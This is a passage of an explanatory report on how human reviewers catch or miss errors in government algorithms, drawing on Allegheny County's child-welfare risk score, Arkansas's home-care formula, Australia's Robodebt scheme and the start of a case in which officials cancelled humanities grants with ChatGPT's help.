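For more than a year after the launch, a software fault gave some families the wrong score. Database queries returned zeros for parts of a family's history, so the model could score parents with several earlier cases as if they had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to study whether staff correct wrong scores, because deliberately giving staff false scores would have been unethical. They recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports up to December 2017 and compared them with the scores staff saw and the decisions staff made. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

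| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct or too high | About 30% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, too low | Almost 60% |
| Displayed as mandatory | 66% |
| Displayed as mandatory by mistake | 57% |

Staff were good at noticing when a score was too low. Families who should have had a mandatory flag were about as likely to be investigated whatever score appeared on the screen, even when it was more than 12 points too low. Staff's suspicions also seem to have been well founded. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county provided services to more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. Investigators don't see the score, so they were not simply agreeing with it.

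Staff were much worse at noticing when a score was too high. Below the top of the range, an inflated score made little difference to whether they investigated, and they still investigated 57 per cent of the families with a mistaken mandatory flag. This may reflect the approval rule, or a greater fear of leaving a child in danger than of visiting a family needlessly. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of sentencing errors in Maryland in which judges did roughly the opposite, tending to accept mistakenly lenient recommendations for violent offences and to discount mistakenly harsh ones. Reviewers may catch the mistakes they have most reason to worry about, so an agency should measure errors in each direction separately.

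The software fault was also unusually easy to work around because screeners had already opened the records containing the correct history. They could notice when a family with a long file had a surprisingly low score. A score based on correct records can still be misleading, and the study provides little evidence about how often staff would notice that.

Staff also seem to have corrected individual cases without realising that the tool was broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing the inputs alongside the score might have helped staff find the fault, but might also have led them to trust those inputs and stop checking the original records. Case-by-case review protected some families, but the county still needed someone to audit the software.

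### The racial gap with and without staff

Cheng and colleagues compared what staff did between 2016 and 2018 with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. They originally found that staff had cut the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children from 20 percentage points to 9. After the county told them about errors in the data, they repeated the analysis in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The corrected figures follow.

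| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| The score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff with the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The comparison somewhat favours staff, because they investigated about 47 per cent of these children, while the hypothetical policy would have investigated about 59 per cent. But the main finding holds even against a much stricter policy. If the county had investigated only the children with a mandatory flag, it would have chosen 32.5 per cent of Black children and 20.8 per cent of white children, a gap of 11.7 points, which is still larger than the gap staff produced.

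The racial gap was almost the same before the tool arrived, so these figures show that staff prevented most of the disparity that the score would have added. They do not show that staff became fairer. Staff also did not simply adjust the results by race. In the original data, they declined to investigate 22 per cent of Black children whom the score would have selected, but investigated 16 per cent of those it would have passed over.

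Rittenhouse and colleagues did find that racial gaps narrowed after the tool was introduced. Before then, reports involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than those involving white children. This gap fell by 3.3 points, mostly among families with high scores, where the screen recommends an investigation by default. The gap in removals from home within three months fell by 1.7 points, or nearly half. The study covers a longer period and counts reports instead of children, which may explain why its results differ from the corrected figures. Two of its three authors helped to build the tool, so independent confirmation would be useful.

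A gap does not by itself show that the county treats families unfairly, because one group of children may be in more danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues tried to allow for this and estimated that, before the tool, a report about a Black child was still 9 to 10 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than one about a white child with the same potential for future maltreatment. This is a serious problem with the human process, and requiring a human decision would not have fixed it.

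Comparing the reviewers' decisions with those the score alone would have produced has been dismissed as purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to replace staff. But critics of the tool worry that a county short of money might one day replace staff with it. The comparison would then be a good reason to keep the reviewers.

This evidence does not show whether the score or the staff were more accurate. In the original paper, the score alone would have been right for 51.0 per cent of children and staff were right for 46.5 per cent. With the corrected data, the figures were 48.4 and 50.4 per cent, and the researchers withdrew any conclusion about which was better. Accuracy is also hard to define because investigating a family affects whether a child enters foster care.

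### What staff knew that the model did not

The most obvious difference is that the model uses the county's records of a family's past, while the screener also hears from the caller what has just happened. If a teacher reports that a child has come to school with no lunch for a week, the screener can ask who is at home, whether anything has changed and how the teacher knows. A father's old jail term may matter less if the screener learns that he moved out years ago.

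Staff were also making a different judgment from the tool, which predicts foster care two years ahead. Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed 13 screeners and supervisors in 2021 and found that they weighed everything they knew about a family and made allowances for the tool's limitations. Grimon and Mills (2025), who studied a similar tool in another county, suggest in *Better Together?* that staff may consider how much an investigation would help. A family might be at high risk but already have a social worker visiting every week, so another investigation might add little. A model trained to predict risk would still rank that family near the top.

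Staff who have more information don't always use it well. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of staff discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. Staff mostly ignored mid-range scores and paid attention to very high or low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said the model lacked context and put too much weight on the past and on particular risk factors. They rarely changed their decisions to match the score.

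Those criticisms of the model are reasonable, but the researchers say staff use them to rationalise disagreements. A screener could say of any family that the model lacks context. To tell good reasons from convenient ones, a county would need to check whether the screener had named a fact the model was missing, and whether families in such cases turned out differently from what the model predicted.

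### Experiments in which people did badly

Experiments outside child welfare are less encouraging about human review. Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran several in which members of the public made simulated government decisions using a risk score. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), participants predicted whether criminal defendants would break the terms of their release. Their predictions were less accurate than the score even when they could see it. They could not judge their own accuracy or the score's, and the score swayed them more strongly towards high estimates when the defendant was Black.

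Their 2021 experiment, with 2,140 participants, is closer to the repair fund because some decisions concerned government loans for home improvements. The score improved participants' predictions but made them more averse to risk, which cut the aid they gave by 8.3 per cent. A council that added a risk score to its repair programme could end up with a less generous policy that no councillor had voted for, even if it told staff they remained free to decide.

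In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc studied automation bias and selective adherence in the Netherlands. Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. They found no sign that people followed advice from an algorithm more than the same advice from a human expert. In a study of 904 people, participants followed advice more often when it matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. This effect did not appear in a study of 1,345 civil servants, conducted soon after the childcare benefits affair. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect might return as memory of the scandal fades.

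Selective overrides have also widened a racial gap in detention. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges saw a risk score but could depart from it. They overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more closely. Kentucky's judges had the same formal power to override a score as Allegheny's supervisors, so that power can't explain why the supervisors reduced a disparity and the judges increased one.

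The results in Green and Chen's experiments were probably poor partly because participants read brief written profiles and could not question anyone. They were repeating the model's task with little or no extra information, and statistical models are usually better at that. A screener who has just spoken to a teacher is in a stronger position. But a lack of information does not explain the results in Kentucky, where judges had access to more than the score, so extra information seems important but not enough.

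### Recent trials with child-protection staff

Two recent randomised trials tested scores with the professionals who make these decisions. In one, Grimon and Mills studied 4,681 cases in a county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to discuss new reports. For a random selection of families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the chance that a child would be removed from home. Teams did not have to look at the score or follow it, but they consulted it in at least 73 per cent of decisions.

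Children had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injury when the teams reviewing their cases had access to the score. These teams investigated about the same share of families as before, but chose more children who were being harmed and fewer who were healthy. Surprisingly, they did not investigate more of the families with high scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score led teams to spend more time on things it left out, such as who lived in the home and what had changed since the last report. The score may have reduced the time they spent searching old records, leaving more for the new allegation.

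The comparison with automation is weaker, because legal and practical obstacles prevented the researchers from including a group in which decisions were based on the score alone. They estimated the results for such a group and concluded that staff with the score would probably have done better than the score alone. Staff seemed to protect Hispanic and low-income children from the excess investigations that the score would have caused, while the score reduced investigations of low-risk Black children whom staff would otherwise have chosen to investigate. Only 4 per cent of the children were Black, so the finding about them needs particular caution.

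*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports the second trial, which covered 4,752 children's cases in Northampton County over 14 months. In this trial, supervisors who saw the score did act more strongly on it. Children at the highest predicted risk received more services and more foster-care placements, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that racial disparities grew. Reports measure safety less directly than injuries do, since some children may have had fewer reports because they were no longer at home.

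These trials are strong evidence that people can use scores well. They do not show that human review works in general, because both tools supported trained staff who had other information about each family, which is a different job from approving a list of 500 automated refusals. The trials also measured the effect of giving staff a score, and neither compared human review with no review in practice.

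### Green's argument against relying on review

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. His main objections are that people often can't do the job these policies give them, and that promising oversight makes a poor system look acceptable. An agency that could not otherwise defend a faulty model can say that a human makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the blame may then fall on a screener who had little influence over the model.

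Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts a system, that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public could then review this case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. By contrast, the legal duties of oversight that many governments now favour usually require a person to be involved, without requiring proof that this person will catch mistakes.

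Allegheny County partly met this standard. The county says it commissioned an ethical review, consulted the community and paid for independent evaluations. But the evaluation of the tool's effects appeared only in 2019, nearly three years after the launch. The tool was the first of its kind, so before adopting it in 2016, the county would have needed a trial to find out how its staff would respond to the scores.

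The best objection to Green is that waiting for proof can also cause harm. If Rittenhouse and colleagues are right, the old process treated Black families substantially worse than white families with the same risk, and a delay would have prolonged this. Grimon and Mills's results suggest that some children may also suffer injuries that a score could help prevent. A randomised pilot answers much of this objection, because it lets an agency collect evidence while using the tool on some cases. But a pilot still needs public approval and someone with the power to end it, as Amsterdam had, or it amounts to launching the tool early.

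Requiring agencies to test their reviewers would be worthwhile even if the rest of Green's proposal proved too slow. An agency can measure how often reviewers reverse wrong recommendations and how often they reverse right ones. An agency that doesn't know these rates should not present its reviewers as a safeguard.

### A wrong summary and the people who can notice it

Human reviewers now check AI-generated text as well as scores. *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 people who worked on or with public-sector AI in the UK, conducted between June and August 2025. One described a social worker who had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. When she read the summary, she found it had "called out something completely different". The participant said the client might otherwise have received the wrong care plan.

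The story is second-hand, and nobody has counted the wrong summaries that went unnoticed. It still shows why this kind of review can succeed. The social worker could compare the summary with the assessment, and she knew enough about the case to recognise that something was wrong. A manager who received only the summary could not have checked it this way, and the social worker might not have been able to either if the council had used the time saved to double her caseload.

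Interviewees also reported little formal training and said that councils rarely discussed error rates or near misses. In services for children with special educational needs, they described a mismatch between the people formally responsible for overseeing AI and those with the authority or ability to act. This fits Green's concern about blame, since a council can name a responsible employee in its policy without giving that employee any way to change or stop the system.

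Experience may be harder to replace than training. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the Allegheny screeners had learned to read family records before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), another study of hotline screening, found that less experienced staff followed the scores more closely than senior staff who had made decisions without them. This may be sensible, since a score could well be better than a beginner's judgement, but new staff who rely on scores may never develop better judgement of their own. With high turnover, a county could eventually have no screeners who had learned the job without a score.

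In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that this loss can happen to experienced people too. He reports that, over time, people relied more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that helped them think through a problem. When the direct-answer systems later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on them were worse at spotting even obvious errors. The article is an opinion piece and gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. But he identifies a weakness in most pilots, which test reviewers while the tool is new and they are still paying attention.

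The public, as well as the staff, may lose understanding. *The Division of Understanding* (Bonomi, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which voters judge policies using knowledge from their jobs. If AI takes over narrow specialist tasks, more people move into work that requires them to see how the parts of a system fit together, which helps them judge complex policies. If AI takes over that coordinating work instead, jobs become narrower and voters find it harder to tell good policies from bad ones. Firms ignore this harm because better-informed voting doesn't raise their profits. The theory is about elections, and the evidence for its link between jobs and knowledge is only correlational, but the concern also applies to welfare agencies. If nobody outside the software team understands how a county chooses families, elected officials will find it hard to ask useful questions about it.

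### When review is likely to work

A reviewer can catch many mistakes and still make the results worse. Imagine that a tool makes recommendations on 1,000 reports and gets 900 right. A reviewer reverses 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations, but also reverses 90 of the 900 right ones. There are now 130 mistakes, made up of 40 that the reviewer missed and 90 new ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, review reduces the total only when:

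share of wrong recommendations reversed ÷ share of right recommendations reversed > number of right recommendations ÷ number of wrong ones

In this example, the reviewer would have to be more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong recommendation as a right one. For a tool that is right 95 per cent of the time, the figure is 19. Review therefore gets harder as the tool improves, unless the reviewer can focus on cases where the tool is likely to be wrong. If one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the county has to weight them differently, as with Smart Check's threshold.

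Independent information helps a reviewer correct a score more than anything else does. Someone who sees only the model's inputs has little basis for knowing when it is wrong. Allegheny's screeners have information from the call and make a recommendation before they see the score, which helps keep their judgement separate. The supervisor sees the recommendation and the score together, and so has less protection against simply following the score. In a sample of cases, a county could have supervisors record a provisional decision before seeing the score, then check how often the score changes it.

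Reviewers also need enough time to use what they know. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance on automated advice. Explanations don't always help. Spatola describes a Stanford analysis that found they reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, such as when checking the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided. A screener with five minutes per call could make little use of a three-page explanation of a risk score. Grimon and Mills's teams had only minutes for each family, but they shared the work, with one person looking up records while another took notes. The score improved equity more in larger teams.

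Reviewers need the authority to override every kind of mistake. In Allegheny, supervisors can reject even a mandatory flag, and did so for 21 per cent of the flagged children in Cheng and colleagues' original data. But a screener who thinks a score is too high must persuade someone else, which isn't required when the score seems too low. That may be reasonable if missing danger is worse than investigating needlessly, but the county should expect more needless investigations. Authority to override also achieves nothing if nobody uses it, as when officials cancelled American humanities grants with ChatGPT's help and without any real review.

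Without feedback, experience can make reviewers more confident but not more accurate. Before the tool, Allegheny's screeners did not learn what happened to the families whose cases they had decided. A county can tell screeners when an investigation finds serious harm, but it is harder to learn about mistakes in cases they turned away. Hospital records, which Grimon and Mills used, could reveal some of these mistakes. The county could also train staff on old cases with known outcomes and put deliberately wrong scores on some of them. It could then measure both shares in the formula without putting any child at risk. Repeating the test every year could show whether relying on the tool had made staff less alert.

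Disagreeing with the tool must not be riskier for the reviewer than agreeing with it. If a child dies after a supervisor rejects a high score, the file will contain the supervisor's signed reasons for doing nothing. A supervisor who follows a low score can cite the tool's score, so a cautious supervisor will override only low scores, however good their information is. The county could ask for brief reasons in a random sample of all decisions, including those that agree with the score, and judge staff on what they knew at the time. It should also avoid targets for the override rate. A target of 5 per cent would push staff to accept bad recommendations when the tool is failing and to reject good ones when it is working well.

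## Formulas that decided benefits in Arkansas and Australia

Supervisors in Allegheny County can reject a risk score, but nurses in Arkansas lost that kind of power in January 2016, when the state began using a formula to set weekly hours of home care for more than 7,000 elderly and disabled people. In the same period, Australia used its Robodebt scheme to demand money back from hundreds of thousands of people who had received benefits. The AI Incident Database lists the Arkansas formula as an AI system, but the formula was a fixed set of if-then rules, and Robodebt's central calculation was simple division.

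### How Arkansas replaced the nurses' judgement

Medicaid, the US public health programme for people on low incomes, pays for aides who help people wash, dress and eat at home. In Arkansas it did this through the ARChoices programme, which aimed to keep people out of nursing homes. Until the end of 2015, a nurse visited each person, asked questions and decided how many hours of care to give. After that, according to *ARChoices*, a guide for recipients by Legal Aid of Arkansas, the law firm that sued the state, the nurse still asked more than 280 questions, but software then sorted the person into one of 23 groups. Each group had a fixed number of hours, and the nurse could not change the result.

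Tammy Dobbs has cerebral palsy, uses a wheelchair and has stiff hands. Arkansas had been paying for an aide for 56 hours a week, the most it allowed, to get her out of bed, help her in the bathroom and make her meals. In 2016 an assessor came with a laptop and asked about her emotional state and how much help she needed with eating and using the toilet. Her condition had not improved, but the software gave her 32 hours. When she protested, the assessor replied, "Sorry, that's what the computer is showing me," according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

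Only about 60 of the answers affected anyone's hours. They included diagnoses such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, treatments such as dialysis, and scores from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent) for tasks such as turning over in bed and getting on and off the toilet. "Eating" meant getting food into the mouth, so someone who couldn't cook but could lift a fork might score as independent. For some people, scoring 3 ("limited assistance") instead of 4 ("extensive assistance") on one of a few tasks meant losing dozens of hours a month. The nurse's judgement therefore still mattered a great deal, but the nurses didn't know how the formula worked and couldn't see how a score would affect the person's hours.

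A state review in May 2016 found that 47 per cent of recipients, about 4,000 people, had lost hours. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) put the average reduction across the programme at 43 per cent, but this seems to be a misreading. According to the summary in Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*, the figure came from a small group of people suing the state, who were describing their own hours. The state released no data on the size of the cuts or increases, so nobody outside it could calculate the real average.

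### The errors that came out in court

One of the people who sued was Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old with advanced dementia who was bedridden and used a feeding tube. The formula had cut her care from 46 to 35 hours a week. At the trial in October 2016, her lawyer, Kevin De Liban, questioned Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who had designed the formula, and asked him to work out her group from her assessment. His answer differed from the one the state's software had given. A lawyer for the state then admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation and said that Jacobs would get her hours back.

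The company that ran the software had installed a version of the formula that left out diabetes-related problems. A separate coding mistake involving cerebral palsy gave hundreds of people the wrong hours, usually too few. The Markup (2020) treats both as mistakes by the company. The company's president accepted that the cerebral palsy problem was its error, but said he had believed the version without diabetes was correct, and New York used it too. Fries later told the state that leaving out diabetes was a close call and not an error, although it had disadvantaged about 19 per cent of recipients. The programme had more than 7,000 people, so leaving out diabetes disadvantaged over 1,300 of them, probably more than the cerebral palsy mistake affected.

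Neither problem came to light through ordinary appeals. De Liban says that at one point before the ruling, 196 people had appealed and nine had won, mostly Legal Aid clients who relied on procedural arguments. Someone whose diabetes the software had ignored would have had to guess that it had done so. Appealing was also financially risky, because people who appealed within ten days kept their hours until the hearing but, if they lost, owed the state for the care they had received in the meantime.

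Officials were little better able to find the faults. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas, the director of the state's ageing division and his senior staff testified that they could not explain the formula and knew of nobody in the department who could. Justia's docket, *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), shows that the court awarded fees for 378.9 hours of lawyers' work on Jacobs's case, which is roughly how much work it took to get the formula's designer to check one person's result.

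### What the courts decided

No court ruled that the Arkansas formula was unfair, although press accounts often describe the litigation as a victory over the algorithm. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), a two-page judgment, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled partly for the state. It rejected Jacobs' argument that the state lacked "ascertainable standards", meaning written rules detailed enough for someone to check whether a decision is fair. Brown and colleagues explain that the judge thought it sufficient that the state had handed over the formula during the case. Jacobs won on notice, so the state had to tell her specifically why it was cutting her hours, referring to her assessment, her group and the formula, but it did not have to explain in general how the formula worked.

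The remedy was correspondingly narrow. The department promised to correct its notices for everyone and began listing which answers had changed since the previous year. It then resumed using the formula. Dobbs got her hours back after the ruling and lost them again once the new notices were ready, but the department restored them while she was appealing.

A second case, in the state courts, did stop the formula for a time. Arkansas must give public notice of a new rule and let people comment. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Financial Impact Statement* for the 2016 rule gave two purposes, raising the rate paid to care providers and merging two older programmes. Neither would have told a recipient that the way of setting hours was changing. Seven recipients sued in January 2017, and the court protected their hours within two weeks. According to the department, the court barred it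 in May 2018 from using the formula on anyone until it had adopted the rule properly, because the notice had not described the change or its significance.

The department issued an emergency rule four days later. The court blocked that as well and held the department in contempt, but the state supreme court reversed the contempt finding in 2019, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). By then the department had gone through the full procedure with an amended formula, and the court had lifted its ban. Public pressure on the legislature made the department abandon the system. Brown and colleagues say the replacement relies less on algorithms, but a manual from the Arkansas Department of Human Services (2024) still describes a computerised assessment of more than 300 possible questions that assigns each person to a tier.

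In Idaho, a federal judge ruled on whether the formula itself was sound, which the Arkansas judge did not do. The state had used a spreadsheet since 2011 to set care budgets for people with developmental disabilities, and refused to reveal how it worked. One recipient, Larkin Seiler, saw his annual budget fall from $52,000 in 2007 to $28,000 by 2012. The case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, came to cover more than 4,000 people. The state had built its formula on 733 of 3,512 records, having judged the rest incomplete or unreliable. Staff also copied scores by hand from about 17 pages, and the state did not update the formula each year, though it knew it should. In 2016 the judge concluded that the results were so unreliable as to be arbitrary, which violated the constitutional right to due process. He also ordered the state to make sure that each person had someone suitable to help with an appeal.

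### Robodebt and the averaging error

Australia pays most working-age benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office's records usually give earnings for a whole year. Under Robodebt, which the government approved in 2015 and automated in 2016, software compared the two sets of earnings. If they differed and the person did not supply better evidence, the software divided the annual earnings evenly across the year's fortnights and recalculated the benefit using that average.

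Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the second half, correctly reporting no income. For simplicity, suppose the full benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $100.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
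| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | $600 |
| Benefit the average would allow | None claimed | $150 |
| False overpayment | $0 | $450 |

The scheme would calculate that she owed 13 × $450, or $5,850, when she owed nothing. The averaged earnings still add up to the $26,000 in the tax office's records, so checking the total would not reveal the mistake. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but people who claim benefits often have casual work or have just lost a job.

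When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, he recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation to the refunds, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

Before automation, an official who saw a mismatch would often ask the employer for payroll records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find payslips or bank statements themselves, and these could be more than five years old. If they had thrown the records away, or the letter had gone to an old address, the government used the average and could add a 10 per cent fee. This reversed the burden of proof, since the law required the government to establish a debt before collecting it. In November 2019 the government conceded this in a case brought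 by Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had taken. With both sides' agreement, the court declared that the averaged figures could not show that she owed anything.

A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. She called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and her findings concerned people rather than software. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way did not comply with the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet said no new legislation was needed. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, who presented the proposal as a minister and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled, which he denies. She found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department that ran the scheme, did nothing of substance when she learned of information showing it was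 unlawful. She also found that another minister, Alan Tudge, had abused his power by using recipients' personal information in the media against those who complained, and that officials had misled the ombudsman who investigated the scheme in 2017.

### Who could notice a mistake

Both governments removed the step where someone who knew the facts could stop a wrong decision. The assessor in Dobbs's home could see her hands and her wheelchair, and a nurse with the old powers could have refused to halve her care. An Australian official who phoned the employer would have learned within minutes that the woman in the example had left her job in the middle of the year. Without those steps, recipients had to find the errors themselves, though they had the least time and money to do so and did not know how the decisions had been calculated. As in the Dutch childcare benefits affair, many people repaid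 money they had never owed because they could not disprove a claim.

A missing check explains only some of the harm. It best explains the cerebral palsy mistake, which nobody intended and a nurse might well have caught. But many of the 4,000 cuts in Arkansas happened because the formula worked as the state intended. Fries's formula determines how much care one group should get relative to another, but state officials chose the actual number of hours for each group. If that number was too low, a nurse checking the file for errors would have found none. Averaging in Australia was also deliberate. The software did what its designers had asked, so more careful programming would still have produced the same false debts. These cases lacked someone who had to give a good reason for the rule and could halt it if there wasn't one.

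### Publishing, explaining and justifying

A government can be open about a formula in at least three ways, and the Arkansas case shows that being open in one way does little to make it open in the others.

The Louisiana Administrative Code's *Resource Assessment and Allocation Process* lets anyone read the formula for a similar system, which also sorts people into 23 groups and uses the group to set their care budget. If Arkansas had published its formula, Fries or another specialist could have compared the state's software with the official version years earlier. Publication would have helped Dobbs much less, because the formula ran to 16 pages of code that the department's own managers could not follow.

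Explaining one result means telling a person which facts produced her outcome and what would have changed it. A useful letter to Jacobs would have listed which answers put her in the 35-hour group and which would have put her in the 46-hour one. Her son could then have seen that an answer was wrong without understanding the other 21 groups. This is roughly what the federal court ordered and what a right to an explanation usually covers. But a complete explanation can still leave a bad rule in place. Australia could have written to the woman in the example, "We divided your annual earnings by 26." That would have been true and easy to understand, but she still would not have owed the money.

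Justifying the rule means giving reasons for it that people could examine and reject. Arkansas would have had to say why a person in Jacobs's group needs 35 hours. It could not have done so because, according to Legal Aid, the department admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind the hours. Australia would have had to say why an annual average was acceptable evidence of fortnightly earnings, but its own lawyers had already advised that it wasn't. Of the three, justification is closest to the relevance condition in accountability for reasonableness, and neither government met that condition.

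Fries argues that ordinary people do not need to understand such a formula. He compares it to his washing machine, which is also complicated, and says that capturing more detail about people's needs serves them better in the end. He has a point about the inner workings, because a simpler formula might have treated people with unusual conditions worse. But a person whose clothes come out dirty can tell that the washing machine has failed. Jacobs's son could see that his mother had fewer hours, but he could not tell whether that was a fault or the intended result.

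### The case for fixed formulas

Arkansas had respectable reasons for wanting a formula. Officials said that the old system was open to favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and two people with the same needs should not get 56 hours and 32 hours because different nurses visited them. Recipients replied that the state had shown no evidence of such bias. The complaint is fair, but Amsterdam's caseworkers had biases that nobody had documented until the city tested for them. The 2024 manual says that an algorithm will give "the exact same result" each time and so remove the interviewer's bias.

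A formula treats the same answers alike, but the assessor who enters them can still show favouritism when choosing between a 3 and a 4. De Liban says that different assessments of the same person, in the same condition, produced wildly different scores, though Fries says that studies suggest this is rare. One assessor correctly noted that a man had no foot problems, but the reason was that he was an amputee.

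Arkansas could not realistically go back to relying on nurses' judgment. Federal officials had approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. In 2018, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, they told the state they would not approve professional discretion as a method. But the state could have kept a formula and avoided much of the harm.

The easiest precaution was a test before launch. Fries and the software company could each have sorted the same few hundred people into groups and investigated every difference. Fries did this for one person during a trial. The state could also have run the formula alongside the nurses for six months without letting it change anyone's care. If the formula had then proposed cutting someone's care from 56 hours to 32 when their condition had not changed, the state would have had reason to recheck either the formula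 or the nurse's earlier decision.

Fries says he advised the state to let existing recipients keep their hours or to adjust them gradually, and to give staff some discretion to change the results, but that officials did not listen. Allowing exceptions brings back some risk of favouritism. The state could have limited that risk by requiring a written reason for each exception and checking every year whether some nurses, or some kinds of recipient, accounted for an unusual share. It is unclear whether federal officials would have accepted this, although a formula with recorded exceptions gives a nurse much less discretion than leaving the whole decision to her. Replacing the groups with points would also have helped, because a one-point difference on one task could then have changed a person's care by an hour or two a week instead of moving her into a much lower group.

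There was also a financial argument for care. Legal Aid of Arkansas reports that, by the state's estimates, an average ARChoices recipient cost $18,170 a year in total, while a person in a nursing home or similar institution cost $50,100. Home care and the programme's other special services made up $8,504 of the $18,170. Cutting that portion by a quarter, roughly the size of Jacobs's reduction, would save about $2,100 a person, so one extra nursing home admission could cancel the savings from 15 people. The comparison is rough because people in nursing homes may be more ill to begin with, but the department would have needed to make it if it had been required to justify the hours it allotted.

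Australia could have kept its data matching, which is a consistent and sensible way to choose whom to ask. The mistake was to treat a mismatch as proof. If officials had used it only as a reason to contact the employer, and claimed nothing until they had fortnightly figures, they would have dropped the case against the woman in the example after the first telephone call. Each case would have cost more and the government would have pursued fewer of them, but it would not have had to refund three quarters of a billion dollars.

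American states now face the same choice. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that Medicaid and food assistance will require more frequent eligibility checks from next year, and that states are giving some of this work to AI. It warns that a small discrepancy, such as slightly different incomes on two applications, can make people lose benefits they are entitled to. A state can avoid repeating Robodebt by continuing to pay until an official has found out which figure is right.

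## Cancelling humanities grants with ChatGPT

In 2025 two American officials used ChatGPT to help them cancel humanities grants. They asked it whether each project related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), without ever defining what they meant by that, and copied the answers into their lists of grants to cancel. Arkansas and Australia had defined their rules, which allowed a court to compare the rules with the results. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, issued by US District Judge Colleen McMahon on 7 May 2026, found the cancellations unlawful on three grounds. The case is unusually well documented because the plaintiffs questioned the officials under oath and obtained their spreadsheets and emails.

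### How the endowment normally awards grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that pays for books, research, archives and museum exhibitions. Panels of experts review each application, and NEH staff then make recommendations to the National Council on the Humanities, which consists of NEH's chair and 26 private citizens appointed by the president. The chair makes the final decision. By law, the chair must receive the Council's advice before deciding, with narrow exceptions such as small grants, but can reject it. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official who has twice served as acting chair, testified that chairs followed the Council more than 90 per cent of the time.

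Congress also set some of the criteria. It told NEH to support work that reflects "the diversity and richness of our American cultural heritage", including the culture of minority, rural and tribal communities. The chair must give particular regard to traditionally underrepresented scholars and institutions when choosing recipients.

NEH almost never cancels a grant it has awarded. Wolfson could recall only a couple of cancellations from his roughly two decades at the agency, and the examples he gave involved recipients who had broken the terms of their grants.

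### From 1,162 descriptions to 1,400 cancellations

In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to end grants connected with DEI, as far as the law allowed. NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since Joe Biden took office in January 2021 and rated each one's connection with DEI, environmental justice or "gender ideology" as low, medium, high or not applicable. Michael McDonald, then the acting chair, testified that the purpose was to identify grants that NEH might cancel, but the ratings did not themselves end any.

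On 12 March, NEH's leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had created to cut spending. Both men were in their twenties, and neither had previously worked in government or managed grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and had sorted the grants he found into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

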